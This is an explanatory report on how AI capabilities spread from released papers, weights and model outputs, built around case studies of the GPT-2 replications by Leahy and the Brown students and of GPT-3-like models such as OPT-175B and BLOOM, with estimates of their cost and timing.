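# Published methods, released weights and model outputs: which spreads AI capabilities fastest

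## What a model release contains, and how others can copy from it

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from the developer that first had it to other actors, such as rival companies, universities, governments or criminal groups. A developer that releases a language model can give those actors a description of how it made the model, the trained model itself, or only the model's text output, which others can collect and train on. Which of these most shortens the time until others have a comparable capability, at what cost, and for whom?

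OpenAI announced its model GPT-2 in 2019 and released the largest trained version 264 days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). Anyone who wanted that version sooner had to rebuild it from the published paper. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the paper and the trained model for R1 together in January 2025, so people who copied it afterward could have used either.

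### How developers make a language model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, the system picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected nodes, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Anyone who has the weights and knows the network's layout, called its architecture, can run and modify the model without training it from scratch.

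The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers produce a model's weights. They first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and decide how much of each source to use. In the next stage, called base training or pre-training, the network guesses the next token across billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and typically needs more compute than the later stages. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations or dollars. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions or reason at length.

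Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can reflect human preferences. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer, and training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers use it to make reasoning models, which write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer.

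Real training pipelines can repeat stages. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built from the same base. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning and used reinforcement learning alone, with rules that rewarded correct answers and a fixed format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned again and ran more reinforcement learning.

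Each stage leaves behind something that a developer can publish or keep:

| Stage | What a developer could release from it |
|---|---|
| Data preparation | The dataset, the filtering code, the list of sources and their proportions |
| Base training | The base model's weights, the training code, the architecture and settings |
| Fine-tuning | The chosen examples, the fine-tuned weights |
| Reinforcement learning | The problems and scoring rules, the algorithm and settings, the final weights |
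| Use | Outputs: the answers, and the reasoning traces if the developer shows them |

The method is the knowledge used throughout training: architecture, training algorithm, data recipe and settings. Developers plan some of it before training starts, but they learn which settings work only afterwards. Code is much the same knowledge in a form that a computer can run. A developer can keep its data, code and weights in-house indefinitely, but it cannot sell a chatbot without giving customers the chatbot's outputs.

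### Most releases are partial

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a closed model as one that takes in text through an interface and returns only text. For an open-weight model, the developer provides the weights, the architecture and enough code for outsiders to run the model and see its full probability distribution. A few developers also release data, training code and weights from intermediate stages, as with the models described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), so that an outsider with enough compute could retrace the training process.

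Open-weight releases seldom come with that much. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about base training. Of the 27 open-weight releases, none met the criteria for access to the training code or for data that others could reproduce. They averaged about 5 points out of 24 and none scored above 10, while all 14 fully open releases scored at least 14. Some of that gap exists because the paper sorted the releases partly by the same criteria. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. But the audit leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a recipe like R1's would have earned no credit. A developer can disclose a lot about one stage and almost nothing about another, so it makes sense to treat weights and method as separate things to copy from.

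### Four routes to someone else's capability

A route is a way for another actor to obtain a capability. An actor that works from the **method** gets only knowledge and has to supply the compute, the training data, and people who can keep a large training run from failing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Following a description of a late stage of training can cost far less, since the copier may be able to apply it to a base model that someone else has released.

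Anyone who downloads the **weights** gets the result of all that spending, but still needs hardware to run them. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated the requirements for two of the best open-weight models of early 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 8 of Nvidia's H100 chips at reduced numerical precision, and 12 at its original precision with the longest inputs. DeepSeek-V3 runs on 8 of the larger H200 chips. The chips alone cost between $200,000 and $300,000. That is roughly a thousandth of the cost of developing a leading system, but most individuals could not afford it and would have to rent chips or use a smaller model. Modifying the weights takes more hardware, since full fine-tuning of the Llama model needs about four times the memory of loading it at its original precision. Some later releases also need more hardware. The Chinese developer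 Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026 and, as Commey reports, recommends at least 64 chips to run it.

Someone copying from **outputs** needs access to the stronger model, a good set of questions to ask it, and a model to train on the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, though this kind of fine-tuning starts from a model that somebody has already paid to train. Because the stronger model must already have the capability, copying from outputs can bring followers closer to the frontier but cannot directly advance it.

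**Bare knowledge that something is possible** leaves the copier to find and pay for everything else. It is probably worth very little to a small university group, but it may be worth a lot to a rich laboratory deciding whether to spend the money. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight similar models, found that Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind already had the engineers, data and compute to build such a model, but seemed to lack insight into how useful it would be.

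Theft and leaks are unauthorized ways to get the weights or the method, so they don't need a separate category. Actors also combine routes, in which case the total savings are not simply the sum of the savings from each route.

### Replication, derivative models and access

Replication means training a new model that matches an existing one, without using its weights. A derivative model is made by further training someone else's released weights. Access means using a model, through the developer's service or from a download, without any training.

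A team that has replicated a model from scratch has learned much of what it needs to build the next one. A team with a derivative model may depend on another developer for its next base model, but nobody can take back the copy it has. The provider of a hosted service can cut off a customer's access at any time.

The labels can overlap. Suppose a university downloads a base model from Meta and fine-tunes it on answers from an OpenAI model. The result is a derivative of Meta's model. If its scores match those of OpenAI's model, it also fits the definition of a replication, even though the university has not shown that it could train either company's model from scratch. Rethink Priorities uses a narrower definition that would exclude this case, because it requires a replication to have the same architecture as the original, be trained from random initial weights, and perform within 2% of the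 original on the same benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models).

### Two meanings of distillation

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The term has a strict sense and a looser one, which require different kinds of access to the teacher.

In the strict sense the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every option, including the wrong ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, illustrate why this helps with a picture of a BMW. A good image classifier gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between them carries information about how the classifier generalises, and the bare label "BMW" leaves that information out. Such tiny probabilities have almost no influence on training, so the researchers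 first flatten the distribution. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for option i, the probability of that option is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Take raw scores of 10 for the BMW, 5 for the truck and 0 for the carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities come to about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they come to about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the student can learn from all of them.

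In their experiments, a big network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the big one's flattened probabilities, it made 74, closing about nine-tenths of the gap. In another run, the smaller network saw no 3s during this training. After the researchers adjusted one number to correct for that, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

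Most people now use "distillation" to mean something cruder. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says developers usually collect text from a stronger model, typically through a paid programming interface (an API), and train their own model to predict it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it common practice to use closed models as teachers and smaller, openly available models as students. Text contains only the tokens the teacher produced, so each example holds less information than the full set of probabilities would, but developers can get text from a closed model. Solaiman and colleagues note that some interfaces also give access to raw scores, though a fully closed model, as Michaelov and colleagues define it, does not.

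Published weights therefore supply a better teacher as well as a model to run. Laboratories still use strict distillation internally, and for good reason. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Qwen3's developers trained small students to match a large teacher's raw scores, and reported better results than with reinforcement learning for about a tenth of the chip time. A teacher can give feedback on every token, whereas a reward in reinforcement learning is one number for a whole attempt. Because the comparison is with reinforcement learning, it does not show how much a copier loses by having only the teacher's text.

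### Measuring how fast a capability spreads

The obvious measure of how fast a capability spreads is the time from a model's announcement until another actor has something comparable. The dates need some care, and Commey proposes recording four for every model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights, and the day a particular kind of actor can use it. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on the day it announced the model and published the weights eleven days later. A small hospital without 64 suitable chips may be unable to use those weights for years.

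In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap it had measured in 2025 was six to ten months. Commey, who cites these results, cautions that the lag between release dates is not the same as the time a given actor needs to obtain a substitute.

A full account of how a capability spreads also covers cost and the number and kind of actors. The cost of the final training run alone can badly understate the total. Including failed runs and preliminary experiments roughly quadruples Rethink Priorities' estimate for GPT-3. A capability that reaches three large companies within a month and one that reaches ten thousand students within a year have both spread quickly, but a policy meant to slow one might do nothing about the other.

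All of these measures depend on what counts as "comparable", which is their weak point. Developers usually establish this with benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap": many benchmarks are out of date, cover a narrow range of tasks, or contain questions that the model has already met in training. Outsiders can rarely rule out that the model has seen the questions, since none of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined met their criterion for disclosing the overlap between training data and test questions. Commey instead judges adequacy for a specified capability, so one model might substitute for another at finding software vulnerabilities but not at carrying out an intrusion unaided. This is more sensible than a single verdict, but one model can then have several replication dates. A loose standard probably overstates the speed of the outputs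 route most, because a student model trained on a teacher's mathematics answers can catch up in mathematics while remaining well behind elsewhere.

### Elapsed time and causal effect

Even if the comparison is sound, a rival matching a model twelve months after its release does not show that the release sped the rival up. The effect of a release is the difference between when the rival succeeded and when it would have succeeded without the release, and nobody can observe the second date. The rival may already have been working on the same idea, and chips get cheaper and training software improves whatever the original developer publishes.

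Rethink Priorities guesses that, without the relevant papers, about six months would have passed before another actor discovered either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it (the patterns that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute). Its 90% interval is 1 to 18 months, which is wide for a case that the study examined in detail.

A release also helps some actors more than others. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable capability. By the same logic, a release helps an actor only to the extent that it is better than that actor's next-best option. Counting replications can also understate how useful a published method is. Once a model's weights are free to download, few people have reason to pay to rebuild it, so a shortage of replications after an open-weight release is poor evidence that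 the method was of no use.

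## GPT-2 (2019): a paper published with the largest weights held back

GPT-2 is a fairly clean test of how fast capabilities spread through published methods, because OpenAI published the paper long before it released the full-size model's weights. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model is a transformer, a standard architecture, with about 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue a short prompt with a page of mostly coherent prose, although a good sample usually took a few tries, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

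### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI had trained four sizes of the model and released them one at a time, smallest first. It called this a staged release.

| Date in 2019 | Weights released | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | The paper, code for running the model, the tokenizer |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data |
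| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the release so far, a template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Older documents call the two smallest models 117M and 345M, because OpenAI at first miscounted the parameters.

The paper and the February post gave the architecture, the sizes and the source of the data, which was 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. OpenAI released the small model with its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the code that defined the network and generated text. It withheld the dataset (called WebText), the training code and the larger weights. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped rebuild the model, says in Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* that OpenAI never released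 the full dataset or the training code, even after November.

In principle, others could also train models on GPT-2's outputs. From May, anyone could download about 250,000 samples for each model size and sampling method. OpenAI meant them for research on bias and on detecting machine-written text, and the write-ups of the two best-documented replications don't mention training on them.

### Leahy's replication

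On 6 June 2019, less than four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the largest model. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. He had never worked with transformers before, or with TPUs, Google's chips for training neural networks.

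The most expensive input was about a week of computing on a large cluster of TPUs, which Google lent Leahy for free. He valued it at about $43,000, according to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community.

Leahy copied the architecture and guessed at what the paper left out, including how OpenAI had scheduled the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and used dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. OpenAI's optimizer, the algorithm that makes the adjustments, needed more memory than he had on the chips, so he used one that needed less. He also scraped his own set of web pages, from newer Reddit links, and favoured long texts in training.

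His first test results were wrong, partly because he had let test data mix with the training data. A week later he published corrected ones in *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019), with help from OpenAI. The measure is perplexity. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word of a test text with N words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

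| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model | Best result before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly news) | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

The last column comes from OpenAI's February post. Leahy's model had as many parameters as GPT-2 and had used at least as much hardware, yet its results on all three tests were worse than the earlier records that GPT-2 had broken. The comparison is a little unfair to his model, since some earlier models had trained on text from the same source as the test. Leahy doubted that his model wrote as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

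Leahy could nonetheless probably have fixed the remaining mistakes at little expense. Rowan Zellers, a University of Washington researcher who had built a similar model, told Shevlane that Leahy had used too little data and had probably missed some important training settings. Zellers thought another month and some more money would have produced far better results. Leahy also believed he had found the faults, but he stopped there. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, had persuaded him that publishing would undermine a useful norm of caution, regardless of the harm this model could do. On 13 June he announced that he would not release it.

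### OpenGPT-2 and OpenWebText

Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students in computer science at Brown University, released the full weights of their version on 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and two days after it released the 774-million-parameter model. Neither student had worked on language models before.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues adapted the training code for Grover, a model of the same type as GPT-2 that writes fake news articles. Zellers's group, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had built Grover and published its training code in late May. *OpenGPT-2* describes changing the training objective to match GPT-2's and leaving Grover's settings mostly unchanged.

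The data took more work. The students collected links from Reddit posts with more than three upvotes, again starting from someone else's scraping code, and extracted the text of each page. They dropped pages in languages other than English, documents shorter than 128 tokens, and Wikipedia, which several standard tests use. They also compared the overlapping five-token sequences in each pair of documents and removed near-duplicates, which they defined as documents with a similarity above 0.5. OpenAI had given few details of its own cleaning, so the students could not tell how closely their filters matched the originals. They wrote to OpenAI's researchers several times and got no useful answer.

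They also published the dataset, which they named OpenWebText, and it has arguably mattered more than the model. In early 2023 it was the most downloaded of about 20,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, with about 1.2 million downloads in February. Facebook had used it to help train RoBERTa, a widely used language model.

Gokaslan and colleagues report that OpenGPT-2's perplexities are similar to the original's on most tests. According to Shevlane, its scores are generally slightly worse than those of the largest GPT-2 and better than those of the 774-million-parameter model. OpenGPT-2 is a successful replication by most standards, though it might not meet a strict 2% threshold like the one Rethink Priorities uses.

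Training the model once with the students' code would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students trained ten models with different data and settings, so the whole project used about $500,000 worth of compute, which Google provided for free. The first model turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone who already knew what to do, and could wait more than a month, might train the model for under $10,000.

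### Paper, code or small weights

Both teams had OpenAI's paper, the code for running the small model and a lot of free compute, but only Gokaslan and Cohen got a good model. Their budget, ten times Leahy's, can't be the main reason, since their first run was their best. The more likely reason is that they used Grover's code, which came with settings that already worked on a corpus of similar size. The two teams also used different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the code. Still, the result fits Zellers's diagnosis and suggests that tested training code is much more useful than a description of the method.

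The paper probably contributed less than its fame suggests. GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of OpenAI's 2018 model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data, and other laboratories were already moving in the same direction. In a January 2019 post, a team at Google wrote about an architecture that might generate realistic long articles. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that this post influenced the decision to withhold GPT-2, because OpenAI wanted to frame the debate before others released similar systems. The paper did add proof that scaling up worked this well, a recipe for the data, and a great deal of attention.

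Both teams trained their replications from scratch instead of starting from the small released weights. The files released with those weights were more useful. Leahy said that OpenAI's code was "basically 80% of what you need", and the Brown students used the released tokenizer. A team could also check its training method by comparing its results with the small model. Leahy's version of the 124-million-parameter model was weaker than OpenAI's, which in hindsight was a sign that something in his set-up was wrong.

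None of this would have helped without compute. Leahy told Shevlane that he had "basically given up" when his borrowed chips turned out to have too little memory. Then Google's research cloud team wrote to ask for feedback, learned what he was trying to do and offered him a bigger cluster. The same Google programme also supplied the Brown students with compute. Grover's developers and Salesforce, which built another model of this kind, also thank Google for help with compute.

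Gokaslan's explanation is that Google stood to gain commercially, since for a while models like GPT-2 were much easier to train on its chips than on anyone else's, and every paper that used the chips advertised them. He also recalled Google asking the students to release their model quietly. NVIDIA, Google's competitor in chips, had a similar incentive. In August 2019 it published Megatron, code for splitting the training of a very large model across many NVIDIA processors, and used it to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters. It did not release that model's weights. Gokaslan said that with Megatron and enough money a high-school student could train a GPT-2. Megatron made later copies easier, but it doesn't explain Leahy's, which came before it, or the Brown students', which was built on Grover.

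### The argument over the delay

OpenAI said in February that it worried people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but said that withholding the weights would limit who did so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences. Some at OpenAI also saw the decision as practice. The senior employee told Shevlane that if the field did not start changing its publication habits while the stakes were low, it would not be ready to change them when it mattered.

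The Brown students replied with *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, arguing that if two beginners could do it, so could a very large number of other people, and an attacker who did it quietly would have the model before the defenders. Cohen told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that withholding slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Zellers had made the same complaint, citing Grover as evidence that a model that writes fake news can also be adapted to detect it.

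The students' claim that "you can too" was an overstatement. An early reader of their post asked whether it meant people with a spare $500,000. The students soon deleted that figure as misleading, with some justification, but even $50,000 was far more than a typical spammer could afford in 2019, and a spammer could not have counted on a gift from Google. Such a gift would have covered a much smaller share of the compute for GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, which needed far more. For an organisation with money and a few engineers, though, the students were plainly right, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

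Yet no full-size model was publicly available until the students released theirs, because companies chose to hold back. Hugging Face said in May that it would not release a larger model before OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, followed the same policy, though it said the risk was overstated. NVIDIA withheld Megatron's weights to avoid bad publicity, according to Shevlane's source at OpenAI. The two students, who had a blog, did not have the managers, lawyers and press officers who can stop a release at a company.

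Withholding the weights also encouraged some of the copying. The Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. Zellers's group decided to build its own model after OpenAI offered only restricted access to one of the smaller versions. Leahy said the project was more attractive because it seemed dangerous. So when people can get a model some other way, they will probably rebuild it from a paper less often than they did GPT-2.

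### What nine months bought

Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a model comparable to the largest GPT-2 out of a malicious actor's reach for about four to seven months, and calls it a partial success. That period ended when others released similar models. OpenGPT-2 appeared in August, and in September Salesforce released CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters, and Zellers's group released the largest Grover. For the last 75 days before OpenAI published its own 1.5-billion-parameter weights, people could get a comparable model elsewhere. The senior employee conceded that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release.

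By then OpenAI had already released most of the capability. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by three sizes of GPT-2. On a ten-point scale, OpenAI reports, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Anyone who wanted to produce believable text gained more from OpenAI's own release on 20 August than from the students' release two days later. They also didn't need to train a model from scratch. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing and got consistent propaganda for each ideology. Even the smallest model could produce convincing fake product reviews after fine-tuning. The capability reached people without much skill or money through the released weights, and the paper contributed little.

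It is much harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but they understood little about machine learning and showed no sign of building anything. This could mean that the delay kept the model from people who would have abused it, or that few people wanted to abuse it in the first place. In OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) expect staged release to affect mainly actors with low or moderate skills, and add that well-resourced groups such as governments are difficult to observe. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team at the time, looked back five years later in an essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. He thought that people who forecast AI risks are often right about what will happen but poor at predicting when it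 will happen or how severe it will be.

The best argument for the delay is that it gave OpenAI and its four academic partners time to study detection and misuse with the larger models. It also made it normal, for a while, for companies to ask whether to publish weights at all. But most outside researchers had to wait along with everyone else. The delay seems to have held back people who couldn't train a model themselves by about six months, and well-funded laboratories hardly at all.

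### The falling cost of a GPT-2

Withholding weights delays others less every year, because training an equivalent model from the published method gets cheaper. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that OpenAI had paid about $43,000 to train the largest GPT-2, using 32 TPUs for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. (Leahy's figure is the same by coincidence.) Training a model with Karpathy's own code, nanochat, now takes about three hours and costs roughly $73, and the model's average score on a set of 22 tests is slightly higher than GPT-2's. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

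Each figure covers a single successful run and leaves out the experiments before it. The $73 model matches GPT-2's test score but is not a copy of it. It uses better data, newer chips and training techniques that did not exist in 2019, so the saving comes from years of published work by many people, and OpenAI's paper accounts for only a small part of it.

Better training code alone can make training much faster. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Each of the 77 records is a new version of the training code, published for the next contestant to build on. METR warns that what works at this size may not work for models hundreds of times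 larger.

Some of the latest savings came from an AI agent that Karpathy set up to test changes on small models and apply the successful ones to the full-size run. According to Apidog, a software company, this cut the time needed to beat GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.65. At the same hourly price, the shorter run would cost about $40.

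## GPT-3 (2020): a published paper for a model few could afford to train

As with GPT-2, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 and withheld the largest model's weights, but this time it also withheld the smaller versions. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its main novelty was few-shot learning. A user could often get it to do a new task by typing a few worked examples, with no further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which OpenAI posted on 28 May 2020, lists the layers, batch size and learning rate for eight sizes of the model. People could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's API.

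For a network of this kind, training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations,

or roughly a hundred times what GPT-2 needed. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), the work took 405 chip-years on a cluster of 10,000 NVIDIA V100 chips. That is about 15 days with every chip running.

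### Who matched GPT-3, and when

Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities is the most detailed account of what happened next. He researched it mostly between April and August 2022, spending about 500 hours and consulting about 30 experts. He calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text token by token, uses all its weights for every token, and took at least 10²³ operations to train. Seven of the nine models in his case studies meet this definition, including GPT-3.

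The definition uses a compute threshold as a rough substitute for performance because developers report different tests, and a model trained mostly on Chinese text is hard to compare with one trained on English. Google's GLaM, for example, beat GPT-3 within 18 months using 2.8 times fewer chip-years, but the definition excludes it because it uses only part of its network for each token.

DeepMind was the first to train a better model than GPT-3. It finished training Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not disclose it for another year. The first GPT-3-like model that outsiders heard about was therefore HyperCLOVA, which the South Korean company Naver announced in May 2021. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind was longer than seven months, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 before the paper came out. Cottier guesses, with low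 confidence, that it finished in October 2019, which would put DeepMind about 14 months behind.

Outsiders waited 23 months after the paper for the weights of a similar model. In May 2022, Meta shared OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3. Researchers had to apply for the full-size weights, and Cottier estimates that about 1,000 people were eligible (90% interval 200 to 3,000). Within months, an international collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM, which anyone could download. Generating 150 million words with BLOOM cost about $240 in rented computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API, although setting it up might take a very good computer science graduate three months.

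*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes its model, OPT-175B, as comparable to GPT-3. On the 14 benchmarks with scores for both models, OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate on average, which just met Cottier's standard for a replication. People who used it were less impressed. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. He has also commented that if he were starting again, he probably would not count OPT-175B as a successful replication. OpenAI had improved its hosted model since 2020, which could have made the comparison unfair, but he doubts that this matters much.

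So 23 months is better read as a minimum. In mid-November 2022, nearly 30 months after the paper, he was still 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

### Why Meta's version cost a seventh as much

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run (90% interval) | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
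| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Chip | NVIDIA V100 | NVIDIA A100 |
| Share of the chips' peak speed achieved | 21% | 47% |
| Energy for training | 1,287 MWh | 324 MWh |

The dollar figures and team sizes are Rethink Priorities' estimates. Better chips, and better use of them, explain most of the fall. The A100 rented for about the same price as the V100 but has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, against 125 trillion. Meta also reported wasting less of that speed. Together these give

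(312 × 0.47) / (125 × 0.21) ≈ 5.6,

which is most of the sevenfold difference. Cottier warns that developers may measure the share of peak speed in different ways, so the match is only approximate.

*BLOOM* (2022) gives energy figures, which provide a check that doesn't depend on chip prices. They show a fourfold fall in energy use. Zhang and colleagues report a carbon footprint one seventh of GPT-3's, but part of that reduction came from cleaner electricity.

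The settings in OpenAI's paper saved much less money. Cottier estimates that knowing them cuts the total compute for a replication by 8% (90% interval 1% to 20%), or about $440,000 for Meta. Training code would mainly have saved time. He guesses that Meta would have finished about two weeks sooner if OpenAI had published its code. EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, would have saved about two months on a smaller model.

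A paper DeepMind published in March 2022 was far more useful. It presented new scaling laws alongside a model called Chinchilla, and they implied that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained on. By Cottier's calculation, a model with only 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 if it trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third of GPT-3's total, and the smaller model also costs much less to run. Meta had already finished training OPT-175B when the paper came out.

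### Compute, engineers and the diffusion cascade

Rethink Priorities ranks access to compute as the biggest obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model, and engineering skill as the second. In an average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries (90% interval 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. Salaries understate how hard it was to get the engineering skill, because few people had experience splitting a network across hundreds of chips and diagnosing failing training runs, and a university could not easily hire them.

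Skill and money are partly interchangeable. Cottier estimates that in 2022 a team with $2 million for compute would have needed the staff and hardware of one of the top three to seven laboratories to train a model like GPT-3. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because they could have afforded more failed runs and less efficient training.

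EleutherAI ran into both problems. Connor Leahy, who had tried to rebuild GPT-2, co-founded the group, which again began with free chips from Google. These were not enough for GPT-3, so CoreWeave, a young cloud company, lent the group better ones in return for help testing its hardware. In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which was clearly weaker than GPT-3 and had used about a sixth of its compute. Sid Black, the model's main contributor, estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the skill to match GPT-3 and lacked only the chips. Cottier thinks this estimate is probably too high, because nobody knows what would have gone wrong at full size.

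The smaller groups could draw on a growing supply of other people's work. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which one developer keeps a model closed while others publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, gradually filling in what the first developer left out. OpenAI did not release the software it used to train GPT-3, but in April 2021 NVIDIA published a paper on training much larger networks across thousands of chips, along with an updated version of its Megatron code. Meta, EleutherAI, BigScience and AI21 all built on that code. EleutherAI also assembled a large public dataset called the Pile, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B.

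On a scale of 1 to 5, he rates the importance of open tools at 5, details accumulated from many papers at 4, and small open models and datasets at 3 each. These ratings are his own judgment, but the high rating for tools fits the GPT-2 case, where the team with tested training code succeeded. The cascade also limits what any one company can achieve by withholding information, since OpenAI could have published less about GPT-3 but could not control what NVIDIA released.

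### The case that the paper was the risky part

OpenAI based its release strategy on the assumptions that the expensive model was the hardest thing for a malicious group to recreate and that the paper contained no truly novel insights. Shevlane reports that some researchers who worry about advanced AI instead saw the paper as the dangerous part, because it showed every rich laboratory that a familiar design becomes far more capable with enough compute and data.

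GPT-3's lack of technical novelty supports this argument. In *28th May 2024*, Willison (2024) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who could recall only one change to the model's design besides its size: it could take in 2,048 tokens at a time instead of 1,024. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop on GPT-3 where researchers found it remarkable that the model's new abilities came merely from scaling up.

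DeepMind and Google were the labs best placed to act on this. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind was already scaling up its language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work on larger language models by six months (90% interval 1 to 18), the same time he thinks an independent discovery would have taken.

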